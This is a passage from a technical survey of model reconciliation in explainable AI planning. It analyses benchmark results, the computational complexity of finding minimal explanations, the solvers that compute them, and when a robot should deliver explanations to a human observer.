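| Satellite | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 3,187 s | 3,600 s |

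The new planner solved 39 of the 75 problems and MEGA-approx solved 22. Most of that difference comes from Elevator, where the new planner solved 14 more. Without Elevator, the totals are 24 and 21 out of 60.

The reported times do not match the description of the experiment. The paper gives a limit of 30 minutes and counts each unsolved problem as 1,800 seconds, so no average should be above 1,800, but eight of the ten averages in its table are at least 2,000. A limit of one hour would explain most of them, including the average of exactly 3,600 seconds in Satellite, where MEGA-approx solved nothing. It would not explain the new planner's average in Gripper, which is 2,302 seconds in the table but would be at least 2,400 if its ten unsolved problems counted as an hour each. Perhaps some of the Gripper runs ended early, for example because they ran out of memory. The numbers of solved problems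 are therefore more useful than the times.

If the time limit was an hour, the Blocksworld averages understate the new planner's advantage. Both planners failed on two problems there. Without those failures, the new planner would average about 103 seconds per solved problem and MEGA-approx 2,122 seconds, making the new planner about 20 times as fast instead of 4.

Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning heuristics, which a search over whole models cannot use in the same way. They used h-max, which estimates the remaining cost as the highest cost of achieving any single remaining fact, and never overestimates it. They suggest that Gripper was an exception because its models had the fewest differences, so heuristics could help less. But Driverlog also had five differences, and there the new planner solved twice as many problems. The planners solved too few problems in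 either domain to show whether this explanation is right.

The stopping rules may account for part of the gap. The new planner can stop at its first acceptable plan, whereas MEGA-approx keeps searching until the observer expects one of the robot's optimal plans. The comparison would have been fairer with a version of MEGA that stopped once no remaining explanation could improve the score.

The experiment favored MEGA-approx in one respect, though, because MEGA-approx, unlike the new planner, doesn't guarantee the best balance. The complete version of MEGA would probably have been even slower, at least in domains where many plans have the same cost.

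The 2024 journal article *Planning with mental models* combines the weighted trade-off with the translation. Sreedharan and colleagues apply the approach to two well-known planning domains and to a robot on a search-and-reconnaissance task. They also include studies with people, which the 2020 paper had left to earlier work. They present the translation as a way to find the best trade-off without the burden of searching through the differences between the two models. This is accurate if the plan only has to be valid, since an ordinary planner can solve the translated problem directly. If the plan must also look optimal and the planner uses the 2019 goal test, some of that burden remains, because every new set of updates that reaches the goal requires solving another planning problem in the observer's model.

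## How hard the computation is

In the worst case, both MEGA and the planner with explanatory actions have to plan in a separate version of the observer's model for each set of updates. Complexity theory can help a builder judge whether a better algorithm could avoid this. It sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need can grow with input size. It works with yes-or-no questions, so "What is the shortest explanation?" becomes "Is there an explanation with *k* updates?"

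### Four classes of problem

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*³. The class P contains the questions that such an algorithm can answer. Checking whether a plan is valid is in P, because a program only has to step through the actions and check each one's preconditions.

The other classes allow more. In these examples every action costs 1, so an optimal plan is simply a shortest one.

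- **NP** contains questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Can the robot reach the far room in at most 12 actions?" is one, and the proof is the plan.
- **coNP** contains questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this 12-action plan optimal?" is one, because a shorter plan proves that it isn't.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** (Sigma-2-p) contains questions of the form "Is there a choice such that, for all replies, some easily checked condition holds?" For example, are there two facts the robot can tell the observer so that no shorter plan then seems to work? The choice is the pair of facts, and the replies are the shorter plans.
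- **PSPACE** contains questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Is there any plan at all?" is one.

The last question is harder than it looks because even the shortest plan can be extremely long. For example, suppose a robot has to turn on a row of 30 switches that all start off. It can turn on a switch only when every switch to the right is on, and doing so turns those off. The shortest plan has 2³⁰ − 1 actions, or more than a billion. A program can still search for such a plan with little memory, because it needs to store only the current state and a step count, not the whole plan.

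A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. Σ₂ᵖ includes NP and coNP, and PSPACE includes Σ₂ᵖ. Most researchers expect these classes to differ, though nobody has proved it.

*On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) shows that checking whether a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete. The check depends only on the plan's length. A plan with 12 actions is optimal exactly when no plan has 11 or fewer, and finding a plan within a limit like that is NP-complete. The paper also shows that checking whether a plan is within a fixed margin of the optimum is coNP-complete. The softer acceptance test for observers who plan imperfectly is therefore no easier in terms of complexity class.

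### Questions that are easy to confuse

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is this plan valid in this model? | in P |
| Is this plan optimal in this model? | coNP-complete |
| Can changes to this model make this plan valid? | mostly NP-complete |
| Does the robot's optimal plan have an explanation? | always yes |
| Does it have an explanation with exactly *k* updates? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a plan that is valid in both models as they stand? | PSPACE-complete |
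| Are there a plan and updates that make it valid for both parties? | PSPACE-complete |

The hard part is finding a short explanation. Some explanation always exists, since the full model patch is one, and Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* that computing this patch takes only linear time.

The NP result concerns model repair, in which a user supplies a plan that the model wrongly rejects. *Change the World* (Lin and Bercher, 2021) shows that deciding whether changes to the model could make such a plan valid is NP-complete in most versions of the problem and easier in a few. Unlike an explanation, a repair doesn't have to match a second, true model, and it only has to make the plan valid, not optimal. A program can check a proposed repair by running the plan once, whereas checking an explanation means ruling out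 every shorter plan.

The word "exactly" also matters because a longer explanation can fail where a shorter one works. For route A, the answer is "no" for zero or one update and "yes" for two to five. But suppose the robot's plan already looks best to an observer who thinks gate P is closed and gate R is open, when in fact P is open and R is closed. One shortcut needs both gates open and another needs both closed. Correcting only one of the mistakes would make a shortcut seem available, but correcting both would not, so the answer is "yes" for zero updates, "no" for one and "yes" for two.

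A program can find the shortest explanation by testing whether one with *k* updates exists, for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until it finds one. If it tests for *at most* *k* updates instead, it can halve the range of possible lengths each time, so 1,000 differences take ten tests.

### Why the explanation problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ

The problem fits the definition of the class. The choice is a set of *k* updates, and the replies are all action sequences shorter than the robot's plan. For any one choice and reply, a program can check in polynomial time whether the robot's plan works in the updated model and the shorter sequence doesn't.

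Sreedharan and colleagues prove the same thing by translating the problem into a logical formula:

∃X, Z ∀Y: φ₁(X) ∧ φ₃(X, Z) ∧ ¬φ₂(X, Y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". X, Y and Z are groups of true-or-false variables:

- X records which updates the robot gives, and φ₁ limits their number.
- Z describes the robot's plan running in the updated model, and φ₃ is true if the plan reaches the goal.
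- Y describes a possible shorter plan, and φ₂ is true if that plan reaches the goal.

Y and Z have a variable for each fact and each action at every time step. The formula also contains a condition for each element of the two models, and the variables in X determine which of these conditions apply. A condition that represents one of the observer's mistakes applies unless the robot corrects the mistake, while a condition that represents a missing element applies only if the robot supplies the element.

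To fit the route example into this format, the modeler can split each route into steps of cost 1, which gives 27 different actions. Route A then has five steps, and Y has to cover every sequence of up to four steps. Allowing the option of doing nothing at any step gives 28⁴ = 614,656 sequences. The formula stays small because it doesn't list them, but it is true only if all of them fail. For *k* = 2, the formula is true when X contains the two updates about A.

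The published φ₁ prevents the robot from giving two updates at the same step but doesn't require one at every step, so it also allows fewer than *k* updates. Adding conditions that require an update at each step and forbid repeats fixes this small gap without affecting the result.

### Why it is as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ

The other half of the proof runs in the opposite direction and turns any two-level formula of a standard kind into an explanation problem. Here is a small example:

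∃x₁, x₂ ∀y: (x₁ ∧ y) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ ¬y)

It asks whether some values of x₁ and x₂ make at least one bracket true whatever y is. The answer is yes, with x₁ true and x₂ false. (The proof uses three terms per bracket, but two are enough to show the method.)

The matching explanation problem has these parts:

- In the robot's model, x₁ and x₂ are both true at the start. The observer believes both are false.
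- The observer also believes that the robot has three tokens, but it has none.
- Both models start with y false and include an action that makes it true.
- The robot's plan has five actions: four fillers and a final action that needs all four. It works in both models.
- The observer can imagine a rival plan that shows both brackets to be false and then uses a token to reach the goal. It needs at most four actions: one to set y, one to check each bracket, and one to use the token.

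The robot's plan therefore looks optimal to the observer exactly when no value of y makes both brackets false. The robot's choice of updates sets x₁ and x₂, which corresponds to the "there is" part of the formula. The rival plans cover both values of y, which corresponds to the "for all" part.

The question is whether the robot has an explanation with exactly two updates, one for each x. There are ten candidates:

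| Updates | x₁ and x₂ for the observer | Shortest rival plan | Explains the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | true, true | 3 actions, with y false | no |
| x₁ and any one token | true, false | none | **yes** |
| x₂ and any one token | false, true | 3 actions, with y false | no |
| any two tokens | false, false | 4 actions, with y true | no |

The only explanations that work set x₁ to true and leave x₂ false, which is the solution to the formula.

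The tokens let the robot use exactly two updates whichever values it chooses. There must be three tokens, because a robot that could correct the observer about every token would rule out all the rivals without solving the formula. The robot's own model has no tokens, so its plan is optimal in that model, as the problem's definition requires.

The construction also has to stop a rival plan from changing y halfway through. Otherwise, if x₁ is true and x₂ is false, a rival plan could check the first bracket with y false, set y to true, check the second bracket and use a token. Those four actions would beat the robot's plan. The proof therefore makes every checking action block later changes to y.

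The construction grows in proportion to the formula, so a fast algorithm for finding explanations would also give a fast algorithm for two-level formulas. The construction also works for "at most *k* updates", because two updates are too few to remove all three tokens.

The two models in this proof differ only in their initial states, as in the route example, so the problem is hard even when the models agree about what actions do. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) shows that a program can convert any differences between two classical models into differences in their initial states, if conditional effects are allowed.

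Their paper is inconsistent about how this extension affects the complexity. Its first theorem is that the problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but according to its related-work section, researchers have yet to establish membership in the class. The theorem looks right, because the short membership argument only requires that a program can simulate a plan in polynomial time, and this is still true with conditional effects.

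### Why explaining a plan can be easier than finding one

Explaining a plan belongs to a lower complexity class than finding one, even though an explanation has to rule out every better plan. This is because the plan is part of the input. Its length limits how long competing plans can be, and the algorithm's time limit grows with that length.

For the 30 switches, the planner receives a description of 30 facts and 30 actions. The explainer also receives a plan with more than a billion actions, so polynomial time for the explainer means polynomial in the length of that plan. The robot still had to do the work of finding the plan first.

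It is fairer to compare explaining a plan with finding one under a length limit of similar size. Sreedharan and colleagues note that finding such a plan is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as a row of that many marks. By that standard, explaining a plan is harder than finding one, assuming the complexity classes differ. If the limit is written in binary, a few digits can represent a billion actions, and the planning problem is PSPACE-complete again. Similarly, Lin and colleagues show that the complexity of checking optimality rises from coNP to PSPACE when the input contains only the plan's length in binary.

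Length has the same effect in Stackelberg planning, where a leader acts first and tries to stop a follower from reaching a goal. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) shows that Stackelberg planning is in general no harder than classical planning. According to Sreedharan and Bercher, its complexity drops to Σ₂ᵖ when the plans have a fixed size. The leader's choice corresponds to the explanation, and the follower's plan corresponds to the rival plan.

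The Σ₂ᵖ result also depends on every action costing 1. If costs can be large, a lower-cost plan can be much longer than the plan it beats. Take any planning problem with *n* facts whose actions each cost 1, and add an action of cost 2ⁿ that reaches the goal immediately. If the original problem has a plan, its shortest plan has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions, so the new action alone is an optimal plan exactly when the original problem has no plan. Checking optimality is therefore as hard as planning, and so is finding a short explanation. Small costs such as 5 and 12 don't cause this problem, because a modeler can split those actions into steps that cost 1.

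### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

When the robot may also choose its plan, the input no longer limits the plan's length. In the simplest version, the observer's model stays unchanged and the task is to find the lowest-cost plan that is valid in both models. This is ordinary planning on the translated problem with the explanatory actions removed. For the four routes, that plan is C.

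The next version allows model updates. In their 2019 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues use their translation to prove that deciding whether this version has a solution is PSPACE-complete, but there is a shorter proof. The robot can always give the full model patch, so a solution exists exactly when the robot's own problem has a plan. The translation becomes useful when updates have costs and the planner has to find the lowest-cost solution.

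Planning about beliefs can be much harder than this. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) studies actions that change only what agents know and whose preconditions are plain facts. Even with those restrictions, its general upper bound is EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

The full problem also requires the plan to be optimal in the observer's updated model. The 2019 paper handles this with an extra test at the goal but doesn't give the problem's complexity class. The following derivation shows the problem is still in PSPACE. Suppose the question is whether some plan and explanation have a weighted sum of at most *B*.

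1. Go through the possible sets of updates one at a time, reusing the same memory. Each set takes one bit per difference to store.
2. For the current set, compute the cost of an optimal plan in the observer's updated model. Do the same for the robot's model. Both are ordinary optimal planning problems, and even an exponentially large cost has only polynomially many digits.
3. Guess a plan one action at a time. Store only the current state and the total cost in each model, along with a step count.
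4. Answer "yes" if the plan reaches the goal in both models, its cost for the observer equals the optimum from step 2, and the weighted sum is at most *B*.

The step count can stop at 2ⁿ for *n* facts, because a plan that is optimal for the observer never repeats a state in the observer's model. The problem stays in PSPACE despite the guessing, because a program can replace guesses with systematic search using only polynomially more memory (Savitch's theorem). It is also PSPACE-hard, because ordinary planning is the special case in which the models are identical. Requiring optimality therefore leaves the problem in the same complexity class as ordinary planning.

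The closest published argument is in Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*. They look for the smallest change to a planning problem after which some plan, or every plan, has a property the user wants. When only the initial state may change, their algorithm tests each possible initial state, and both the "some plan" and "every plan" versions are PSPACE-complete.

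When preconditions may change and every plan must have the property, the upper bound is much higher, at NEXP^NP. Here, each combination of facts that a precondition allows or forbids counts as a separate change, so a modified precondition can be exponentially large. In model reconciliation, the robot chooses only from a list of differences between two written models, so each candidate fits in memory.

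If the designer also limits the plan to a modest length, the full problem drops to Σ₂ᵖ. The "there is" part then chooses both the plan and the updates, and the "for all" part covers the shorter rivals as before. The problem is therefore in no higher class than explaining a fixed plan, which fits the earlier finding that MEGA-approx took about as long as the fixed-plan search. A length limit is often realistic, since plans in most common benchmark domains have polynomial length, according to *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014).

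### Monotonic explanations

None of these papers gives a complexity class for minimally monotonic explanations, but another derivation places them in Σ₂ᵖ when the plan is given and every action costs 1. An explanation is monotonic only if no shorter plan would work after any further set of true updates. Considering every set of updates as well as every shorter plan does not add a level of difficulty, because the two "for all" conditions combine into one. The robot chooses an explanation, which must then hold against every combination of further updates and a shorter plan.

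The problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The proof changes the earlier construction so that the observer wrongly believes two facts for each x, "x is true" and "x is false". If the robot leaves both uncorrected, the observer sees a one-step shortcut to the goal. A limit of one update per x then forces the robot to correct exactly one belief in each pair, and the remaining belief sets the value of x. Rival plans need a value for every x to reach the goal, so any further correction only removes rivals. With a suitably longer robot plan, a monotonic explanation within the limit exists exactly when the formula is true.

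### What the results mean for a builder

If the classes differ, as most researchers expect, no algorithm can find shortest explanations in polynomial time on every problem. A builder is then better off looking for a feature of the task that makes the problem easier. Several restrictions lower the class when the plan is given and every action costs 1:

- If the observer only doubts that the plan works, the problem is in NP, because a program can check an explanation by running the plan once.
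- If the observer asks about a few particular alternatives, the problem is also in NP. The program runs those plans too and ignores all others.
- If the designer caps explanations at a small fixed number of updates, the problem is in coNP. There are then few enough possible explanations that, if none works, a short proof can show why each one fails.
- If a fast algorithm can find the observer's best plan, the problem is in NP, because that algorithm can check any proposed explanation.

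The last case covers the collapsed building, as long as the robot only moves around inside it. The robot's state is then its location, and standard route-finding algorithms are fast even on large maps. But each door the robot can open or close may double the number of states, so a building with 30 doors can have more than a billion states per location.

Finding an optimal plan can be much harder than finding any plan. For tasks where actions never make a fact false, *The Complexity of Optimal Monotonic Planning* reports that finding a plan takes polynomial time but finding an optimal one is NP-hard. ("Monotonic" here describes the tasks, not the explanations.) A builder who requires plans to be optimal in the observer's model should therefore time an optimal planner, not one that returns the first plan it finds.

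Complexity class is a poor predictor of how long a particular problem will take to solve. Finding minimally complete explanations and finding minimally monotonic ones are in the same class, yet the monotonic ones took far longer to find in the Rover problems. Problems in a high class can still be solved in practice. In benchmarks by Sreedharan and Bercher, even a plain search over models solved every problem, probably because the explanations were short. A rough estimate of the search time, like the one for MEGA, is more useful than the class to someone building a system.

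## Finding the shortest explanation for a fixed plan

Sometimes the plan cannot be changed. A safety officer may have approved route A before the mission, or the robot's battery may be too low for any detour. The builder then can't choose a compromise such as D and only needs to find the shortest explanation for A.

Fixing the plan also limits the length of the rival plans a solver has to consider. The original breadth-first search over observer models runs without this limit, calling an optimal planner for each model it tests. Three newer solvers build the limit into the problem. They count steps rather than costs, so in this section every step costs 1, and route A has five steps, B has three and D has seven.

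### The hitting-set method

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, by Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, describes the first of these solvers. It encodes each model as logical formulas for successive time steps, so a plan is optimal if the goal can't be reached at an earlier step. The plan's optimality follows from the robot's formulas but not from the observer's, and the solver searches for the fewest robot formulas that would make it follow from the observer's too.

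A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Whenever a candidate explanation fails, the solver computes a set of updates such that every successful explanation includes at least one of them. Its next candidate is a smallest hitting set for all the sets found so far.

Suppose the observer knows that A works but has heard nothing about damage elsewhere. As far as they know, B and a four-step route H might be open. The robot can tell them four things: B's floor is gone, H's gate is jammed, the stairwell that B and H share is flooded, and the point on D is clear.

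1. The first candidate is to say nothing. It fails because B might be open. The solver adds as many updates as it can without ruling out B, which are the ones about H's gate and D. It had to leave out B's floor and the stairwell, so every explanation needs at least one of those two.
2. The next candidate is a single update, say B's floor. It fails because H might be open. The solver can add the update about D without ruling out H, so every explanation also needs either the stairwell or H's gate.
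3. The stairwell alone meets both conditions. Once the observer knows about it, no route can be shorter than A, and the solver returns this one update.

Breadth-first search would test between two and five models here. With a hundred irrelevant updates instead of the one about D, it might test 104, but the hitting-set solver would still need at most three rounds. Each round takes more work than a single test, though, because the solver has to enlarge the failed candidate and then find a smallest hitting set.

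The result is a shortest explanation because adding statements never stops a conclusion from following. If a set of updates fails, all of its subsets fail too, so every successful explanation must contain at least one update from outside that set.

The authors compared their hitting-set solver with the 2017 model search on 12 problems from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. When they removed one precondition or one effect from each of the observer's actions, both solvers usually took a few seconds or less. However, on one BlocksWorld problem with a five-update explanation, the hitting-set solver took 125 seconds and the model search took 9.5. When they removed several preconditions and several effects, the shortest explanations had five to eight updates. The model search solved none of these 12 problems within 25 minutes, while the hitting-set solver took between 0.2 and 137 seconds.

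A formula is a smaller unit than a model update. In a 2022 example from Vasileiou and colleagues, the observer doesn't know that someone can switch off a generator. The missing action has one precondition and one effect, so the robot would give two model updates to explain it. The logical explanation has eight formulas, because it needs four rules at each of two time steps. They suggest grouping the copies of a rule at different time steps. A builder who wants short explanations should do this before searching, because otherwise the solver minimizes a count that partly depends on the length of the plan.

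### Two objections and a revision

In 2022, Sreedharan and colleagues argued that this method does not solve the original reconciliation problem. Their first objection concerns how the solver handles false beliefs. If the two sets of formulas contradict each other, the solver deletes enough of the observer's formulas to remove the conflict before it starts searching. After that, it can only add formulas.

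Suppose the observer wrongly believes that pressing a button opens a gate and that the gate leads to a shortcut. If the robot's plan doesn't involve the button or the gate, the two sets of formulas may be consistent with each other, so the solver deletes nothing. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that the observer will always see a shorter plan.

That conclusion is too strong, although the complaint is fair. The robot's formulas include a rule for each fact that lists the actions that can make it true. The list for the gate is empty, and the solver can add that rule to the observer's formulas. Those formulas would then imply that pressing the button opens the gate and that nothing can open the gate, and therefore that nobody can ever press the button. The shortcut disappears, so the solver does return an answer. But the robot never tells the observer that the button doesn't open the gate,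 which is what the observer needs to know.

The second objection is that the method makes the plan valid first and optimal afterwards. If the plan doesn't work in the observer's model, the published procedure is to "add the missing actions as part of the explanation", but it doesn't specify how much to include about each action. Even the smallest set of updates that makes the plan valid can be the wrong starting point for making it optimal.

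For example, suppose the robot enters a dark room and leaves through a hatch. The observer thinks that opening the hatch requires light. The robot can say that it doesn't, or that entering the room turns on the light. Either update makes the plan valid. But the observer also thinks that a side door, which offers a shorter way out, opens whenever the light is on. In fact the door also needs a key, which the robot doesn't have. If the robot says that entering turns on the light, the observer will expect it to use the side door, so it has to mention the key as well, and the explanation has two updates instead of one. A solver that settles validity first can't take this into account when it chooses between the two updates.

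Both problems arise because the hitting-set argument assumes that adding information to an explanation never invalidates it. This holds when the robot only adds formulas to prove that no shorter plan exists, but not in the full problem, where a new precondition can make a valid plan fail and withdrawing a false belief can reveal a shorter plan.

Vasileiou and colleagues have since published two other versions. The 2022 article that contains the generator example uses a best-first search, which always tries the lowest-cost explanation next. It removes any of the observer's formulas that contradict the candidate, then tests validity and optimality together. This avoids the second problem but doesn't use hitting sets, so the search is close to the original, with a logic solver replacing the planner. The researchers found it faster than the original when explanations were long or plans were short.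 They also offer a faster approximation, which first corrects the observer's formulas that conflict with how the robot's plan unfolds. Its explanations may include corrections that the observer didn't need.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) revises the hitting-set algorithm to return two lists, one of statements to add and one of beliefs to withdraw. The paper's worked example is abstract, but it fits a building with two doors. The robot knows that at least one door is open, that an open south door would cause a draft, and that there is no draft. The north door must therefore be open. The observer agrees that there is no draft but believes the south door is open. The revised algorithm lists the first two facts as statements to add and the observer's belief about the south door as one to withdraw.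 The earlier version would have deleted that belief internally without reporting it.

The revision is clearly better, but it still searches for beliefs to withdraw only when the two sets of formulas contradict each other, so it would withdraw nothing in the button example. It also ranks explanations only by the number of additions, so it would choose one addition with three withdrawals over two additions with none.

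### A leader, a follower and a shorter plan

In their June 2026 paper, Sreedharan and Bercher instead give two ways to translate the whole problem into a form that existing planners can solve. One uses Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and wins if the follower then cannot reach its goal.

The translated problem has two copies of every fact, and both start out as the observer believes them to be. It then proceeds as follows:

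1. The leader gives up to *k* updates. Each one changes a fact in both copies and uses up one of *k* tokens.
2. The leader stops explaining and executes the robot's plan, step by step, in the first copy.
3. The follower wins if the plan got stuck or missed the goal.
4. The follower also wins by reaching the goal in the second copy with fewer actions than the robot's plan.

If the follower cannot win, the leader's updates are an explanation after which the plan is both valid and optimal. Neither of the 2022 objections applies, because the same game covers both validity and optimality, and the leader can remove a false belief as easily as it can add a missing fact.

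The observer is again one who knows from the start that B's door is unlocked. With two tokens, the leader can clear both points on A and execute the route, but the follower then takes B in three steps and wins. With a third token, the leader can also reveal that B's floor is gone, which leaves no route of four steps or fewer, so the follower loses. The builder can raise *k* from 0 until the leader wins.

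The second translation uses nondeterministic planning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes. A solution must reach the goal whichever outcomes occur. Behnke and Steinmetz had already pointed out that a nondeterministic planner can solve Stackelberg problems by treating each of the follower's choices as a possible outcome.

Here the planner gives its updates and executes the robot's plan as before. A series of test actions follows, one for each step a shorter plan could have. Each test action has one outcome for every action in the model, so every short sequence of actions occurs in some branch. If a sequence includes an impossible action, the planner marks that branch as failed. The explanation works if no branch reaches the goal legally.

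Anyone implementing these translations should check the printed definitions against the descriptions in the text. The starting state of the Stackelberg version leaves out the *k* explanation tokens, and the leader couldn't explain anything without them. In the nondeterministic version, the final check doesn't require the test actions to have run, so a planner could skip them. The test actions also lack an outcome for doing nothing, so after route B reaches the far room in three steps, the fourth test action would move the robot away again or mark the branch as failed, and the planner would miss route B.

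A solution to the nondeterministic version has to cover all 614,656 short sequences in the route example when doing nothing is an option, though many lead to the same state. The Stackelberg version has the same competing sequences, but its follower can search for one good plan, so the solution doesn't have to cover every branch. Sreedharan and Bercher tried both because researchers have spent much longer improving nondeterministic planners than Stackelberg ones, which might have made up for the nondeterministic problem being harder.

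Both translations assume the models differ only in their initial states. The modeler can convert other differences into initial facts by adding a marker fact for each element that differs, much like the switches used with explanatory actions.

### The 2026 benchmark

Sreedharan and Bercher compared the two translations with breadth-first search and the 2021 hitting-set solver. They took five problems from each of four standard domains and made five versions of each by randomly adding or deleting five facts in the observer's initial state. Each solver had 30 minutes for each of the 100 resulting problems.

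The table shows how many of each domain's 25 problems each solver solved, followed by its average time. Ranges run from the fastest of the five original problems to the slowest. All times cover solved problems only.

| Domain | Actions | Average shortest explanation | Breadth-first | Stackelberg | Hitting-set | Nondeterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40–84 | 2.8–3.6 | 25, 9–16 s | 25, 2–7 s | 25, 1–3 s | 10, 56–771 s |
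| Driverlog | 200–574 | 1.4–2.4 | 25, 3–50 s | 25, 4–19 s | 25, 5–455 s | 3, 7 s |
| Rover | 277–892 | 1.0–2.0 | 25, 2–19 s | 25, 0.9–30 s | 15, 10–52 s | 0 |
| Zenotravel | 3,498–12,512 | 1.4–2.0 | 25, 5–50 s | 25, 0.2–328 s | 5, 130 s | 5, 0.2 s |

Breadth-first search and the Stackelberg version solved every problem. The hitting-set solver solved 70 and the nondeterministic version solved 18, so the long history of nondeterministic planners did not make up for the harder problem they had to solve. Of the 20 original problems, breadth-first search was fastest on 10, the hitting-set solver on the five from Blocksworld, the Stackelberg version on four, and the nondeterministic version on one, by 0.02 seconds.

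The simplest method did so well because the benchmark suited it. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute its success to short explanations, which averaged between 1 and 3.6 updates. The small number of differences also helped. Five differences give 32 possible observer models, so an exhaustive search would solve only 32 planning problems. With 30 differences and a six-update explanation, breadth-first search might have to test 768,212 models. The benchmark therefore provides very little evidence about how the method performs when explanations are long.

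In Blocksworld, which had the longest explanations, breadth-first search was slower than both the Stackelberg version and the hitting-set solver on all five problems. Long explanations may be the reason, but Blocksworld also had by far the fewest actions, which helps the other two methods. The Stackelberg version gives the follower a separate copy of every action for each step of a possible shorter plan. In the largest Zenotravel problem, a plan of the domain's average length would give the follower about 80,000 actions. The benchmark can't separate the effect of long explanations from that of small problems.

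The two methods also differ in how predictable their running times are. On the third Driverlog problem, breadth-first search averaged 50 seconds with a standard deviation of 99, because its time depends heavily on how many updates the robot has to give. The Stackelberg version averaged 19 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.15. A robot that has to explain itself before a deadline may be better off with the Stackelberg version, even where breadth-first search is usually faster.

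The hitting-set solver did much worse here than in its original tests. A likely reason is the size of the problems, since the solver needs more formulas as the number of actions and time steps grows. The two studies also used different implementations of the model search, so their times are not directly comparable. The 2026 paper doesn't report the length of the explanations each solver returned, so it doesn't show how often the flaws described in 2022 made a difference in practice.

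### Quantified formulas and counterexamples

The complexity proof for this problem turns it into a quantified formula, which existing programs can solve. In 2022, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed running such a program with increasing values of *k*. The 2026 paper repeats the suggestion. Its membership theorem outlines the encoding for problems with conditional effects, though a later passage treats the theorem as unproven.

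Sreedharan and Bercher also mention ordinary satisfiability solvers and methods that learn from counterexamples. A counterexample method might keep a list of the plans it has found that are shorter than the robot's. In each round it would look for the fewest updates that make the robot's plan valid and every plan on the list invalid. It would then use a planner to search the updated model for another such plan, and stop if there was none.

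For the observer who knows about B's door, the first round would choose the two updates about A, and the planner would find B. The second round would add B's missing floor, and the planner would find nothing shorter. This requires solving two planning problems, compared with 12 to 15 for breadth-first search. The method resembles the hitting-set solver, but it would test validity and optimality together and could withdraw false beliefs. The 2026 benchmark included none of these approaches.

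### Choosing a solver

Breadth-first search is the sensible default if the robot is likely to need three updates or fewer. It worked with more than 12,000 actions, needs no translation, and handles unequal action costs and every type of model difference. It mainly needs a fast optimal planner.

The Stackelberg version is worth trying first if explanations are likely to be longer and the problem has at most several hundred actions. It is less convenient when action costs vary, because the modeler has to split costly actions into steps. It is also untested on differences in preconditions and effects, which the modeler has to convert into marker facts.

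The hitting-set solver suits small problems in which the observer is missing many preconditions or effects but holds few false beliefs about what actions do. A builder who uses it should run an optimal planner once in the observer's updated model to confirm that the explanation works, though this does not show that it is the shortest. Present results give little reason to choose the nondeterministic version.

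None of these solvers has been shown to work well on problems with thousands of actions and long explanations. For those, the builder can settle for an approximate explanation, or let the observer ask about particular alternatives so that the robot only has to rule those out. When the explanation's length is hard to guess, a computer with spare processors can run breadth-first search and the Stackelberg version in parallel and use the first answer.

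## When to explain: before, during or after execution

The solvers for a fixed plan return a set of updates but do not specify when the robot should give them. The robot can explain the whole plan before it moves, explain each part just before that part matters, let its actions show the facts, or wait until someone asks.

### The options for route A

| When the observer learns that the two points are clear | What this saves | What it risks |
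|---|---|---|
| Both at the entrance | The plan makes sense from the first step, and the observer can object before the robot moves. | The observer may forget parts of a long explanation, and the robot may explain points it never reaches. |
| Each just before the robot gets there | The observer takes in one fact at a time. | The robot seems to be making a mistake until the last update, and it may lose radio contact before then. |
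| Each by watching the robot drive through | The robot sends no messages. | The observer has to be watching, and first sees the robot head for an apparent wall. |
| Both when the observer asks | The robot sends no messages if nobody asks. | A confused observer may not ask, or may stop the robot instead. |

Waiting to be asked for an explanation is risky, because an observer who doesn't ask may still not understand. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people may put off asking someone they trust for an explanation, even when that person's behavior puzzles them.

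The second option has a less obvious problem. Suppose route A has five steps of cost 1, the two points lie at the start of the second and fourth steps, and the robot explains each point when it reaches it. A planner that uses explanatory actions accepts this schedule because it checks the observer's beliefs about an action only when the robot executes that action. The schedule also passes the optimality test, which Sreedharan and colleagues apply to the whole plan with all of its updates. It costs the same as explaining both points at the entrance, so the planner does not favor either.

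But an observer who judges the whole plan at the start would reject it. They expect C, and after the first update they still think A is blocked. For three of the route's five steps, the robot seems to be heading for a dead end, and a commander with a stop button might well press it. To prevent this, the designer can require all explanations to come first, or make the planner check what the observer expects at each step.

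### Explaining an action before its first use

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that any explanation of an action should come before the robot first uses that action. If the Fetch robot tucks its arm and only then explains that tucking also lowers its torso, the observer has to revise what they thought had happened. The planner's record of the observer's beliefs also becomes wrong, because a late explanation doesn't change the recorded beliefs about earlier actions. The record would still show the observer believing that the torso is up, although a real person would probably work out that it is down.

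The rule also speeds up planning because it leaves fewer places to put each explanation. The Fetch robot's plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, drive and put the block down. If the robot explains one fact about tucking and one about driving, there are 30 ways to fit the two explanations into the plan. The rule leaves eight. Putting both explanations at the start leaves two, one for each order. The reduction is much larger with more explanations and longer plans.

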